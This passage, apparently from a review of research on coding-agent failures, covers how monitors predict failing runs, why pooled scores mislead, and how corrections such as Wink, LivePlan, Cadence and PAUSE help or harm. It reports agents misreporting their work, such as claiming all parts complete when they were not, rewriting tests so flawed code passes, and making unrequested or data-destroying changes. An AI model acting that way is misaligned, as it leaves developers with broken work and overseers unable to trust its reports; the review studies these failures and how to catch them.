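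A later study, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), found almost no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model was given business decisions about whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence about money already spent. Among people, that sentence raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. For the model, the difference was zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most two points in the other three. Naming the experiment in the instructions or telling the model to be agreeable made no difference.

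Both studies therefore suggest that a model deciding alone does not escalate by default. Each study covers only one model, though, and the scenarios made the right decision unusually clear. Bose's stories stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would cost less. A coding agent usually has less clear evidence, such as an error message that might mean the plan is wrong or might mean one more edit will fix the problem.

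The record can also make an agent persist in a way that looks like escalation. An agent working on a false theory fills its context with reasoning and edits that assume the theory is true, so the amount of misleading text grows with the amount of work done. Bose's method could separate the two in a coding run by keeping the false statement and the files the same and changing only the stated amount of work the agent has already done. If the agent held on to the theory more firmly after 50 reported steps than after 5, that would be evidence of something like a sunk-cost effect.

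Not all models persist with a wrong theory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the two models playing games whose rules they had to discover. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory and play by it. GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on a theory at all. In one game it correctly identified a mirror effect on the screen, but instead of acting on this it considered whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Telling an agent to abandon its plan sooner might help with the first kind of failure and worsen the second.

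### Correcting an error without outside feedback

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether language models, like people, miss errors in their own writing that they would catch in someone else's. It places a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and keeps everything else the same. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge it needs but isn't using it in its own reply.

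The "blind spot" is the proportion of this ability that goes missing when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 models and about 2,000 problems, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. A model that reached the right answer 80 times in 100 after a user's error would therefore do so about 28 times after making the same error itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and almost never show anyone noticing a mistake halfway through. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

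All 14 models answer without reasoning at length first. In models trained to reason at length, the blind spot was small, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Today's leading coding agents run on reasoning models, so this weakness probably explains little of their trouble. Tsui also inserted the errors artificially. When the test used mistakes that models had made themselves, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those mistakes when they appeared in a user's message. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest.

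That is consistent with Li's (2026) finding, reported in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. A strong model makes fewer careless slips, so a larger share of its errors are ones it cannot recognise. If so, a better model could fail less often overall without being better at correcting its remaining mistakes.

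Outside feedback helps with this kind of error because it adds information the model didn't have. The tests in Rahman and colleagues' bug reports did this, and so did the corrected steps in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The corrected steps were much more specific, however, because they showed the agent what to do, while a failing test shows only that something is wrong.

An agent can find the right file without correctly diagnosing the problem. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which, in 72% to 81% of failed runs, the agent had already identified the file that needed changing. Failed runs were also longer than successful ones, and the 2026 paper concludes that agents spend the extra steps going back over work they had already done. Some of those agents may still have been looking for the faulty line, but searching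 further for the file would not have helped them.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) addresses the problem of knowing that something failed but not why. Its method, Loci, is for conversations in which an assistant gathers requirements. Suppose a traveller asks for a direct flight that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m., and the assistant records the time as before 6 p.m. Every flight it offers will be wrong. When the traveller rejects one, the assistant can't tell from the rejection alone which requirement it misunderstood.

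Loci considers every flight the traveller might really want and checks which recorded requirements would have ruled it out. In an invented example, three possibilities remain after the rejection:

| Flight the traveller may want | Probability | Recorded requirement that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m., direct | 60% | Time |
| 3 p.m., one stop | 30% | Direct |
| 7 p.m., one stop | 10% | Both |

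The chance that the time is wrong is 60% + 10%, or 70%, and the chance that "direct" is wrong is 40%. The two add up to more than 100% because both could be wrong at once. Loci deletes a requirement if its score is very high, asks the user about it if the score is moderate, and otherwise leaves the record alone. In free-form conversations, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative tested.

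By the same reasoning, when a customer of the shop complains of a wrong bill, the possible causes include the function, the receipt layout and a false claim that nothing else uses the function. The claim is worth checking because it is quick to test and, if false, would explain the bill. Loci can't be applied directly to code because it needs a list of everything the user might want, and software has no equivalent list of possible faults. Its tests also assumed that users answered reliably. In software, though, an agent can verify many of its claims with a single command.

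### Telling the causes apart in one run

An investigator can learn a lot by checking what evidence the agent had. The agent in the website run had no feedback until step 23, whereas the agent in the sudo run misread output it already had. The shop agent's tests passed only because it had rewritten them, which suggests the workspace was the cause. If an agent justifies a step by citing its own earlier statement, without new evidence, the record is a likely cause.

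Asking the agent why it went wrong is a poor substitute. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared models' explanations of an error with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanations sometimes didn't match. An agent asked about the shop run may well give a sensible explanation that has little to do with what caused its choices.

An experiment gives a firmer answer. The investigator starts from the end of the failed run and continues it under four conditions, keeping or clearing the context and keeping or restoring the workspace. In this table, a run "succeeds" if most of its continuations do:

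| Main cause | Keep both | Clear context only | Restore workspace only | Clear and restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Workspace | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Record and workspace, each enough to cause failure | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Something else | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The shop run would probably fall in the third row, since either the false statement or the rewritten tests alone could mislead the agent. An investigator who restores only the workspace should tell the agent that the files are back in their earlier state. Otherwise, the agent may fail because its record mentions edits that no longer exist.

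A run in the last row needs more information or a more capable model. To find out which, the investigator can give the agent the evidence it lacked, such as a test showing that the code charges $10 for a $90 coat, and let it continue. If it succeeds, the problem was missing feedback. If it fails, the investigator can also supply the diagnosis. An agent that still fails probably doesn't know how to do the task, or has been left with files it can't repair.

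*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a way to check the files separately. It replays a coding run, stops after each step, applies the known correct fix and runs the tests. If the fix still works at the end, the agent could have finished the job from there. The method needs a known fix, and two ways of applying it gave very different answers in the study. A fix can fail merely because the agent has edited the same lines, a conflict that a person could resolve in a minute.

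Tsui's experiment suggests a further test for runs where the agent's record seems to be at fault. The investigator removes the false statement from the record and puts it in the user's message as something a colleague believes. If the agent now searches the whole project before relying on the claim, it could doubt the claim but did not do so when the claim was its own. If it accepts the colleague's claim as readily as its own, authorship was not the problem, and the agent needs a rule to check such claims whoever makes them.

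As when testing a label, each condition needs several continuations. The investigator should also run the task from a clean start a few times. If the agent almost always fails those runs too, the investigator can't learn much from the comparisons about why the agent stayed on the wrong path, since it may never have had a realistic chance of finding the right one.

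## Noticing a failing run while it is still going

A developer or a monitor (a program that raises alarms) watching a run in progress has to use the steps so far, most of which look ordinary, to decide whether to intervene. Someone diagnosing a finished run already knows that it failed and can read all of it. Delay makes a mistake harder to fix because later work builds on it. In the shop run, checking the agent's claim at step 3 would have taken one more search. By the end, someone had to go through a rewritten function, altered tests and a new receipt layout.

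### How developers find out

In everyday use the monitor is usually the developer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions that developers had logged publicly. A language model picked out 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and human annotators judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misreported their own work in 23% and went beyond the request in 10%.

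Developers often found the problem by using the result. One asked an agent to recheck a task item by item, and the agent reported that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in five of those the damage was outside the project. In one, the developer reported that an agent's changes to a login service destroyed existing user data.

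These low figures depend on someone being there to object. Only 1,504 episodes reached a visible fix in the log, and in 91.5% of those the agent made the fix after the developer complained. Agents corrected themselves in 3.0%. That number understates self-correction, because the study included only episodes in which a developer objected, and developers don't object to mistakes that an agent quietly repairs. Zhao and colleagues found such repairs in most successful runs. The 3.0% is better treated as a reason to worry about the mistakes that remain when the agent hands its work back. Developers who delegate larger jobs from the command line also have more at stake. In those sessions, 39% of the damage reached beyond the code to the wider project or to external systems, compared with 14% in code editor sessions.

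### Signals in the record

Repetition is the easiest signal to check automatically. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat when the agent makes an earlier tool call again with identical arguments and gets the same result, so the step adds no information. But an agent that changes one line between attempts at the wrong fix never repeats itself exactly. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser measure, the length of the longest sequence of text shared by two consecutive steps, divided by the length of the earlier step. This can catch near-repeats, though it would still miss the shop agent, which moved steadily from one sensible step to the next.

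A harness can also flag an error message that the agent's next steps ignore. This alarm would have gone off in the sudo run but not in the website run, where the failed command printed nothing. Such alarms are easiest to build for the most visible errors, but they add least there because agents already handle those errors best. Tang and colleagues found that agents corrected about 20% of malformed commands unprompted, a far higher share than for other mistakes, because the shell reports such errors at once.

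Edits outside the request show up in a list of changed files. One developer in Tang and colleagues' data asked why a slide was appearing in landscape, and the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the whole presentation. A person has to read the list, because many legitimate fixes touch files that weren't mentioned in the request. The list also doesn't show whether an edit to the right file is wrong. In the shop, the change to the price function looked relevant, but the changes to its existing tests were worth questioning.

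The last signal is an untested claim of success. In four of the *AgentSWE* reports that contradicted the records, the agent said code worked when its final version had never been run. A harness can catch this by checking whether any test ran after the last edit. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) found that on web-browsing tasks, a real check just before the agent declared the task complete distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

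A passing test is weak evidence when the agent wrote the test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the last one left, and ran hidden tests after every request. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. Agents completed 66% to 84% of individual requests, yet on average only 51% of chains ended with code that passed every hidden test. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. Asking a model to review the finished work also helped little, as its verdicts were right 53% of the time.

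### Long runs and hard tasks

A long run seems a natural warning sign, since an agent in trouble keeps going. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested this on 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%.

The relationship reversed when agents were compared on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. The likely explanation is that hard tasks take every agent longer and are also solved less often, so a long run mostly indicates a hard task. The reversal doesn't mean that working longer helps, because the comparison is between different agents, and the better ones may be more thorough. Each agent also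 attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether an agent's longer attempts at a task are its worse ones.

Agents' early behavior looked more promising. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag early editing, but they also found that each agent starts in much the same way whatever the task. Claude 3 Opus, for example, began editing at once on both simple and complex tasks. Such a monitor would therefore flag nearly all of one agent's runs and almost none of another's. That could help someone choose an agent, but it would do little to identify which of that agent's runs are in trouble.

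### Pooled and within-task prediction

Researchers usually grade a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For a pooled AUROC, the two runs can come from anywhere in the benchmark, while for a within-task AUROC, both must be attempts by the same agent at the same task.

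Suppose a monitor knows nothing about a run except which task it is on. It sees two attempts at an easy task and two at a hard one:

| Run | Task | Outcome | Monitor's estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Succeeds | 10% |
| 2 | Easy | Succeeds | 10% |
| 3 | Hard | Succeeds | 50% |
| 4 | Hard | Fails | 50% |

Run 4 is the only failure, so there are three pairs of a failed and a successful run. The monitor correctly rates run 4 as riskier than runs 1 and 2, but ties it with run 3, so its pooled score is 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. Runs 3 and 4 are the only pair from the same task, so its within-task score is 0.5. The pooled score makes the monitor look good, but its ratings give no reason to stop run 4 and let run 3 finish.

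The two scores are linked by a formula, where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and agent:

pooled score = w × within-task score + (1 − w) × score on all other pairs

In the example w is one third, but in real benchmarks it is far smaller. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found that w was at most 0.07% in the collections of repeated runs they studied. At that share, going from guessing to perfect discrimination within tasks would raise the pooled score by less than 0.001.

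Published monitors report pooled scores of 0.85 to 0.94. On a collection of 80,036 runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached 0.945 using only how often each model had failed each task. One released monitor scored up to 0.72 before the agent had taken a single step, but its within-task score stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. The researchers also settled the question that Mehtiyev and Assunção's data left open, finding that the length of the run so far gave a score of 0.50 when the model and the task were both fixed.

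Some signal appears later in a run, mainly for weak models. On runs by three older Llama models, the within-task score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. On 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder, it stayed at chance through the first twenty turns. Across 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so better models may be harder to monitor. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 runs and also found that within-task prediction was at chance after 20,000 tokens.

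Reasoning outside coding shows the same pattern. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published type of probe. The probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer to a maths problem will be right. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. On 192,315 other solutions, a score calculated from the results of other attempts at the same problem, without using the attempt itself, reached 0.873.

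Bulut did find an exception in three of 22 problems. The model rarely failed these three, but when it did, the failed attempts stood out from the first few tokens. On two of them, the failed attempts were also four to six times shorter, because the model had answered without reasoning. If this carries over to coding, which nobody has shown, an automatic monitor would work best on routine jobs that the agent nearly always completes, where a bad run may look unlike the others.

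Early mistakes can be harmful even when early scores are weak. Shen and colleagues found large early drops in the chance of success, but only by restarting the agent many times. The step that caused the drop looks ordinary to a monitor that reads the record once. That may also be why the monitor in Zhao and colleagues' study, which read the text of each run, missed most of the runs that had already locked in.

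### Stopping runs early

Even a monitor that only recognises hard tasks can save money by stopping work on hopeless ones. Pham and colleagues built AgentStop for agents that run on a laptop, where a failed run drains the battery. For each step, it uses the ten least probable tokens the model chose (a sign of low confidence), the length of the output, and the overlap with neighbouring steps. A small classifier uses these signals once, after a set number of steps, to determine whether to stop.

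Pham and colleagues tested AgentStop with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified. A failed run used about twice as much energy as a successful one. Stopping runs at step 5 cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. The monitor scored between 0.6 and 0.7, but the agent attempted each task only once, so there were no good and bad runs of the same task to compare, and the result can't show whether AgentStop detects bad runs or hard tasks. On question-answering tasks, stopping too eagerly increased waste, because ending a good run early loses the energy it has already used.

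The agent's own forecast is another possible signal. In *BAGEN* (2026), the model estimated at each turn whether it could still finish, and the harness stopped the run when the model's answer was no. This cut token use in failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Whether such savings are worthwhile depends on how else the tokens could be used. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Choosing tasks by their token use and estimated chance of success solved 162 tasks, while taking them in turn solved 53. In a similar test, adding an early-stopping monitor to the first policy did not increase the number of tasks solved. They calculated that the monitor would need a within-task score of about 0.84 to 0.93 to help, depending on the budget, but early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. The replay assumed that each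 task's average token use was known in advance, which favors the first policy.

An alarm that only prompts a person to check the run can be less accurate than one that stops it, because its false alarms each waste a few minutes instead of a whole run.

### Counting false alarms

How much to trust an alarm depends on how often the agent fails. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor that catches 68.3% of failing runs when set to wrongly flag 25% of good ones. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 runs by a weak agent, with the 81.2% failure rate that Pham and colleagues measured, and to 1,000 runs by a hypothetical strong agent that fails 20% of the time.

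| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 812 | 200 |
| Failing runs flagged | 555 | 137 |
| Good runs flagged | 47 | 200 |
| Alarms that are right (precision) | 92% | 41% |
| Successes left if every flagged run stops | 141 of 188 | 600 of 800 |

The same monitor's alarms are right nine times in ten for the weak agent but less than half the time for the strong one. At these rates, false alarms outnumber correct ones once the failure rate falls below about 27%. The table probably overstates the monitor's precision on the strong agent, whose failures are likely to be harder to predict. If a monitor can't tell which attempts at a task will fail, its precision on that task equals the task's failure rate. For example, if the agent fails a task half the time, the monitor stops one good run for every bad one.

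Acting on an alarm can also break a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a monitor with a pooled score of 0.94 on agents that answered questions or controlled a simulated household robot. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. One model's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed. They show that intervening helps only if

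failure rate > d ÷ (r + d)

where r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of good runs that it ruins. In a trial on 50 household tasks, it rescued about 12% and ruined about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to pay. It failed 89% of the time, and the full test showed a gain of 2.8 points. By the same formula, an agent that fails 20% of the time needs an intervention whose rescue rate is more than four times its ruin rate. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating both on about 50 tasks before switching a monitor on.

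### Checks that don't need a prediction

An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the agent's beliefs instead of predicting how the run will end. Before the first edit, the agent lists the few assumptions its plan depends on and, for each one, runs a command whose output could prove it wrong. In the shop run, the agent would search from the project's top folder to test whether anything else uses the price function. In the website run, it would print the current folder to test whether it is inside the repository. The operator or the harness should read the output and not just the agent's summary, because the shop agent had already misjudged one empty search result.

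No experiment described here tests this routine directly, but the evidence indirectly supports it. Tang and colleagues attributed 41% of wrong diagnoses to agents that acted before gathering enough information. In Shen and colleagues' study, the largest drops usually came at or before the first edit, when there is little to undo.

Later checks should come at fixed step numbers. A check set a quarter of the way through a run can't be applied live, because nobody yet knows how long the run will be. A step limit also helps control cost, if it is based on successful runs on similar work. In Pham and colleagues' test, no run succeeded after step 60, but a stronger agent on harder tasks might need many more steps.

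When the agent reports success, the operator can run the project's tests from before the agent's changes against the new code. Restoring those tests takes one Git command, and the agent can't influence the result by editing them. Some failures will be legitimate because a request can change what the code should do, but each of those needs a reason. In the shop, the original tests still expected the price after discount, so they would have failed if someone had run them.

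## Correcting the agent without stopping the run

When someone spots a mistake in a run, the easiest response is to tell the agent and let it continue. In the shop run, the developer might write after step 8 that the search at step 3 covered only the documentation folder.

The harness adds such a correction to the end of the context without removing anything. The agent's claim that nothing else uses the price function is still there, along with the reasoning that relied on it, and the rewritten function and tests are still in the workspace. To recover, the model has to give the correction more weight than its own earlier statements, then work out which later steps depended on the false claim and undo them.

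A harness that inspects each step before carrying it out can discard a bad one, add a correction and ask the model for another, so the bad action never changes the files. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) argues for acting at this point because feedback on recent steps may arrive after a harmful action has run. But discarding one step helps only if that step is the problem. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) points out that when an agent has been stuck for a long time, it is unclear how far back the problem goes.

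### Nudges during the run

Meta runs a correction system, Wink, on a coding assistant that thousands of its developers use. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (*Wink*, 2026) first categorized the problems in runs that developers had marked with a "dislike". They then used a language model to look for the same problems in about 42,800 runs from five weeks of ordinary use, and found at least one in 29.2% of them. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7% and got stuck in loops in 5%.

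Wink has a second model read the record every few steps while the agent keeps working. If the second model finds a problem, the harness inserts that model's instructions into the agent's context after one of its next actions, and the developer doesn't see them. In one run, a developer had asked for a particular code-review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began reading the code itself. Wink repeated the request with the right settings, and the agent then used the tool.

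Nanda and colleagues had a language model judge 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. It judged that the agent recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. An agent counted as recovered if it made progress and did not repeat the behaviour that prompted the intervention in the next 15 steps, whether or not it finished the task. In a small manual check, about 86% of the recoveries the judge reported were real. The figures have no comparison group, and some agents had already corrected themselves by the time the intervention arrived.

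The two experiments with comparison groups show smaller effects. In one, Wink corrected the agents in some runs and only watched in others. Its checks found misbehaviour 15.1% of the time with corrections and 18.6% without. That gap understates the benefit, because the first problem in a run always comes before the first correction. In the other, a 15-day trial on live traffic, engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session when Wink was on, and token use fell by 5.3%. These averages include the many sessions in which Wink found nothing to correct. Neither experiment measured whether the finished code was correct.

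The researchers also examined a sample of runs in which the agent did not recover. The agent ignored the correction in 37% of these runs and ended the task too early in another 22%.

Advice given on a fixed schedule can derail a run. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) describes a bug-fixing agent that received advice from a stronger model every five steps. At step 10 the agent opened the code that contained the bug. The advisor wrongly concluded that the agent had not found this code yet and told it to keep exploring. By the time the advisor suggested a fix, after step 15, the agent had decided to finish without one.

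Their own system, LivePlan, calls the advisor when fixed rules detect one of ten patterns, such as a repeating loop, a long stretch in the same phase of work, or an attempt to submit a fix without testing it. LivePlan blocks the most serious of these before they run and adds advice for the rest. The table shows success rates on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks.

| Agent's model | No corrections | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
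|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Across the three models, scheduled advice rescued 99 runs that had failed without it and broke 44 that had succeeded. LivePlan rescued 92 and broke 11, so its advantage came from breaking fewer runs. The comparison slightly overstates that advantage, because the counts cover only runs in which a method intervened. LivePlan intervened in fewer runs, and chance failures in the others did not count against it.

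Rules can't catch a mistaken idea that leads to orderly behaviour. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan on 300 bug-fixing tasks, and no rule fired in 35 of the 152 failures. In those runs, the agents changed the wrong code, changed the right code incorrectly or fixed only part of the problem. LivePlan would probably have missed the shop agent's mistake too, because that agent searched, edited and tested in the expected order.

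Cadence has a strong model review the record and choose between adding advice and discarding the agent's next step. It waits longer before the next review after giving advice, and returns to reviewing every five steps after discarding a step. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the success rate was 17.0% without help, 34.0% with plain advice every five steps and 42.3% with Cadence. When Cadence could only give advice, the rate fell to 35.0%.

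Discarding a step was the decisive intervention in 88 of the 112 successful runs that the researchers thought would otherwise have failed. In one of these runs, the agent had to fix a bug in how a web framework deletes records. It changed the ordinary deletion code, but the bug was in a separate shortcut for simple records. Cadence discarded the agent's attempt to submit and pointed the agent to the shortcut, and the agent then fixed the bug.

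### One plan before the first edit

PAUSE intervenes only once, when the agent first asks to edit the project's source code. By then the agent may already believe something false, but it has not yet changed the source code to match that belief. Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) chose this moment after studying 500 runs by Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model. The first source code edit came a median of 60% of the way through the run, after the agent had read files, tried to reproduce the bug and run tests. The choice also fits Shen and colleagues' finding that most of the damage is done by the first edit.

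The harness blocks the edit, and a separate model, the planner, reads the task and the record so far. The planner can't see the blocked edit or run any commands. It writes one plan with the likely cause of the bug, the code to change and the reasons for the repair. The harness adds the plan to the agent's context as a user message, and the agent continues but doesn't have to follow it.

With PAUSE, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as planner, Qwen3-Coder solved 325 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 251 without help. The planner cost about five cents per task. LivePlan reached 309 with the same planner. SICA, which has a model review the run repeatedly, reached 338 but spent nearly nine times as much on the planner as PAUSE. Neither result differed significantly from PAUSE's.

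In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues tested which part of the intervention mattered. For 223 failed runs, they restored the context and workspace to the last reasoning step the agent recorded before it first edited the source. The agent then continued from that point under different conditions.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered, of 223 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| A warning that its last reasoning step might be wrong | 13 |
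| A plan from a separate call to its own model | 12 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 |

Asking the agent to think again or giving it a plan from a model no better than itself achieved almost nothing. Most of the gain came from the strongest planner. Patel and colleagues could not rule out that some of this gain was memorization, because the benchmark's bugs and fixes are public and the planner may have seen them in training.

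The timing of the restore mattered less than the choice of planner. The researchers also restored the failed runs to other points and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new plan at each. On the 161 tasks they could compare across all four points, restoring to the usual point recovered 56 runs. Restoring to just before the edit or to 90% of the way through recovered 50 each, and restoring to 20% recovered 43. None of the paired comparisons was statistically significant. The weak result at 20% may mean that a planner needs some evidence to work from, but it could be chance. In a smaller test on 29 runs, waiting for a later edit recovered 15, the same number as using the first edit.

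PAUSE is also limited to detecting edits made with the harness's editing tool to source files that already exist. It can miss changes an agent makes with shell commands, which may be why the gain was only 6 percentage points in one harness, against 15 to 17 in two others. It would probably not have paused the website run, where the agent was creating new pages.

### How much the old context hurts

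Patel and colleagues also gave the GPT-5.6 Sol plans for the 223 failed runs to fresh agents, which started from the original files with a full step budget. These agents solved 81 tasks, only two more than the resumed runs, and made twice as many model calls as the resumed runs did. The small difference in tasks solved suggests that the old context does not do serious harm once an agent has a good correction.

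This is a favourable case for the old context because the restored part ended before the first source edit, so it included the agent's investigation but no failed repairs or tests rewritten to match a mistake. The fresh agents also partly depended on the old run, since the planner had read its record. If the record misled the planner, both groups received the same bad plan.

The old context looks more harmful when the agent gets no plan. Only 9 of the 223 runs recovered when the agent simply continued, whereas the same agent, also without a plan, solved about 46 of the same tasks (20.6%) in separate fresh runs. The comparison is not controlled, and the set-ups probably differed, since the fresh runs used about half as many tokens as the originals. The agent was also set to always pick the most likely next word, which makes a resumed run likely to repeat itself.

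Even so, the two comparisons together suggest that an old context mostly keeps an agent on its existing course, and that a specific, well-founded plan can change that course. Someone with such a plan has little reason to discard a sound investigation, but someone who can only say "try again" probably has reason to start over.

### When corrections do harm

The same kind of correction can help one agent and hurt another. SWE-PRM (Gandhi et al., 2025) uses a process reward model, which judges the steps of a run as well as its result. The model checks recent steps for known problems, such as redundant searching or looping, and sends the agent written feedback. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tested SWE-PRM on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer. With feedback, the success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4% for the weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 66.6% to 63.4% for the strongest,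 Qwen3.6-27B.

The paper's explanation is that intrusive prompts disrupt a capable agent's reasoning. The reviewer's ability may matter just as much, since the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025 and may have been little help to a newer model. In the LivePlan experiments, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified without help and gained five points with the newer MiniMax-M3 as its advisor. In the PAUSE experiments, resuming with plans from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, lowered the total number of solved tasks from 228 to 217.

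Patel and colleagues also resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded, to measure how much of the damage came from the plans themselves. Of these runs, 26 failed with the weaker model's plans, 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 10 with no plan, so the stronger planner appears to have added no harm beyond ordinary variation.

An accurate alarm does not prevent this harm. Vasudev and colleagues' monitor predicted failure well but cut one model's success rate by about 26 points. They traced the damage to interventions at the start of a run. On question-answering tasks, nearly all of it came in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. When the system undid the agent's first action, the agent often dropped a right answer and began needless searches, which set off further alarms.

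The corrections in that study either undid an action or gave a bare warning, without explaining what was wrong. When the researchers replaced the warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, the model whose success rate had fallen most did even worse. It succeeded 64.0% of the time without intervention, 36.7% with the plain warning and 24.7% with the explanation. Even a perfect monitor, one that intervened only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised success rates by just four to eight percentage points.

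These were short tasks with at most 15 steps, so the numbers may not carry over to coding, but the study's formula allows a rough comparison. With PAUSE in the OpenHands harness, the agent solved 106 of the 273 tasks it had failed alone (39%) and failed 22 of the 227 it had solved (10%). At those rates, intervention increases the number of tasks solved once the agent alone fails more than about 20% of them, compared with 82% in the household-robot trial. Both rates partly reflect chance, because an agent that simply repeats a set of tasks also solves some it had failed and fails some it had solved.

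An agent that already succeeds four times in five would therefore gain little from PAUSE, even if the rates held. They may well not, because a strong agent's remaining failures are probably harder to fix. Cadence also helped less as the agent improved, adding 25 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15 with Qwen3-Coder and under 5 with GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues attribute the last drop partly to GPT-5-mini's shorter runs, which gave Cadence fewer chances to step in.

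Most of these experiments used a stronger model to correct a weaker one. Someone already running one of the best models may have no stronger model to use, so a useful correction has to come from information the agent hasn't seen, such as a test result or a fact about the business.

### When to correct, and what to write

The best time for a planned review is just before the first edit to existing code, when there is evidence to review and little to undo. After that, corrections make sense when there is a specific reason, such as a failed test or a search result that contradicts something the agent claimed. A person or harness should block a harmful action before it runs, because advice added afterwards can't undo it. A prediction that the run will fail is not enough reason to interrupt it, particularly in the first step or two.

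A useful correction tells the agent something it didn't know. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) gave different kinds of feedback to coding agents that had settled on a wrong solution. On one task, describing the error was enough to get the agent unstuck. On another, that worked only sometimes, but naming the root cause worked in all five runs. Generic feedback could make an agent rewrite a lot of code without improving it. Similarly, in LivePlan, DeepSeek-V3 solved 34.1% of tasks when the advisor wrote about the specific problem, but 25.0% when it received only standard messages, such as a reminder that it was repeating itself.

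Specific advice is dangerous when it is wrong, because agents tend to follow it. Liu and colleagues describe a stronger model that studied a finished run and wrote a new plan for the next attempt. The plan sent the agent to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps trying to find it and ended without a fix, although it had solved the same task before without the plan. An adviser who is unsure should therefore give the agent a way to check the advice. For the shop run, the message might read:

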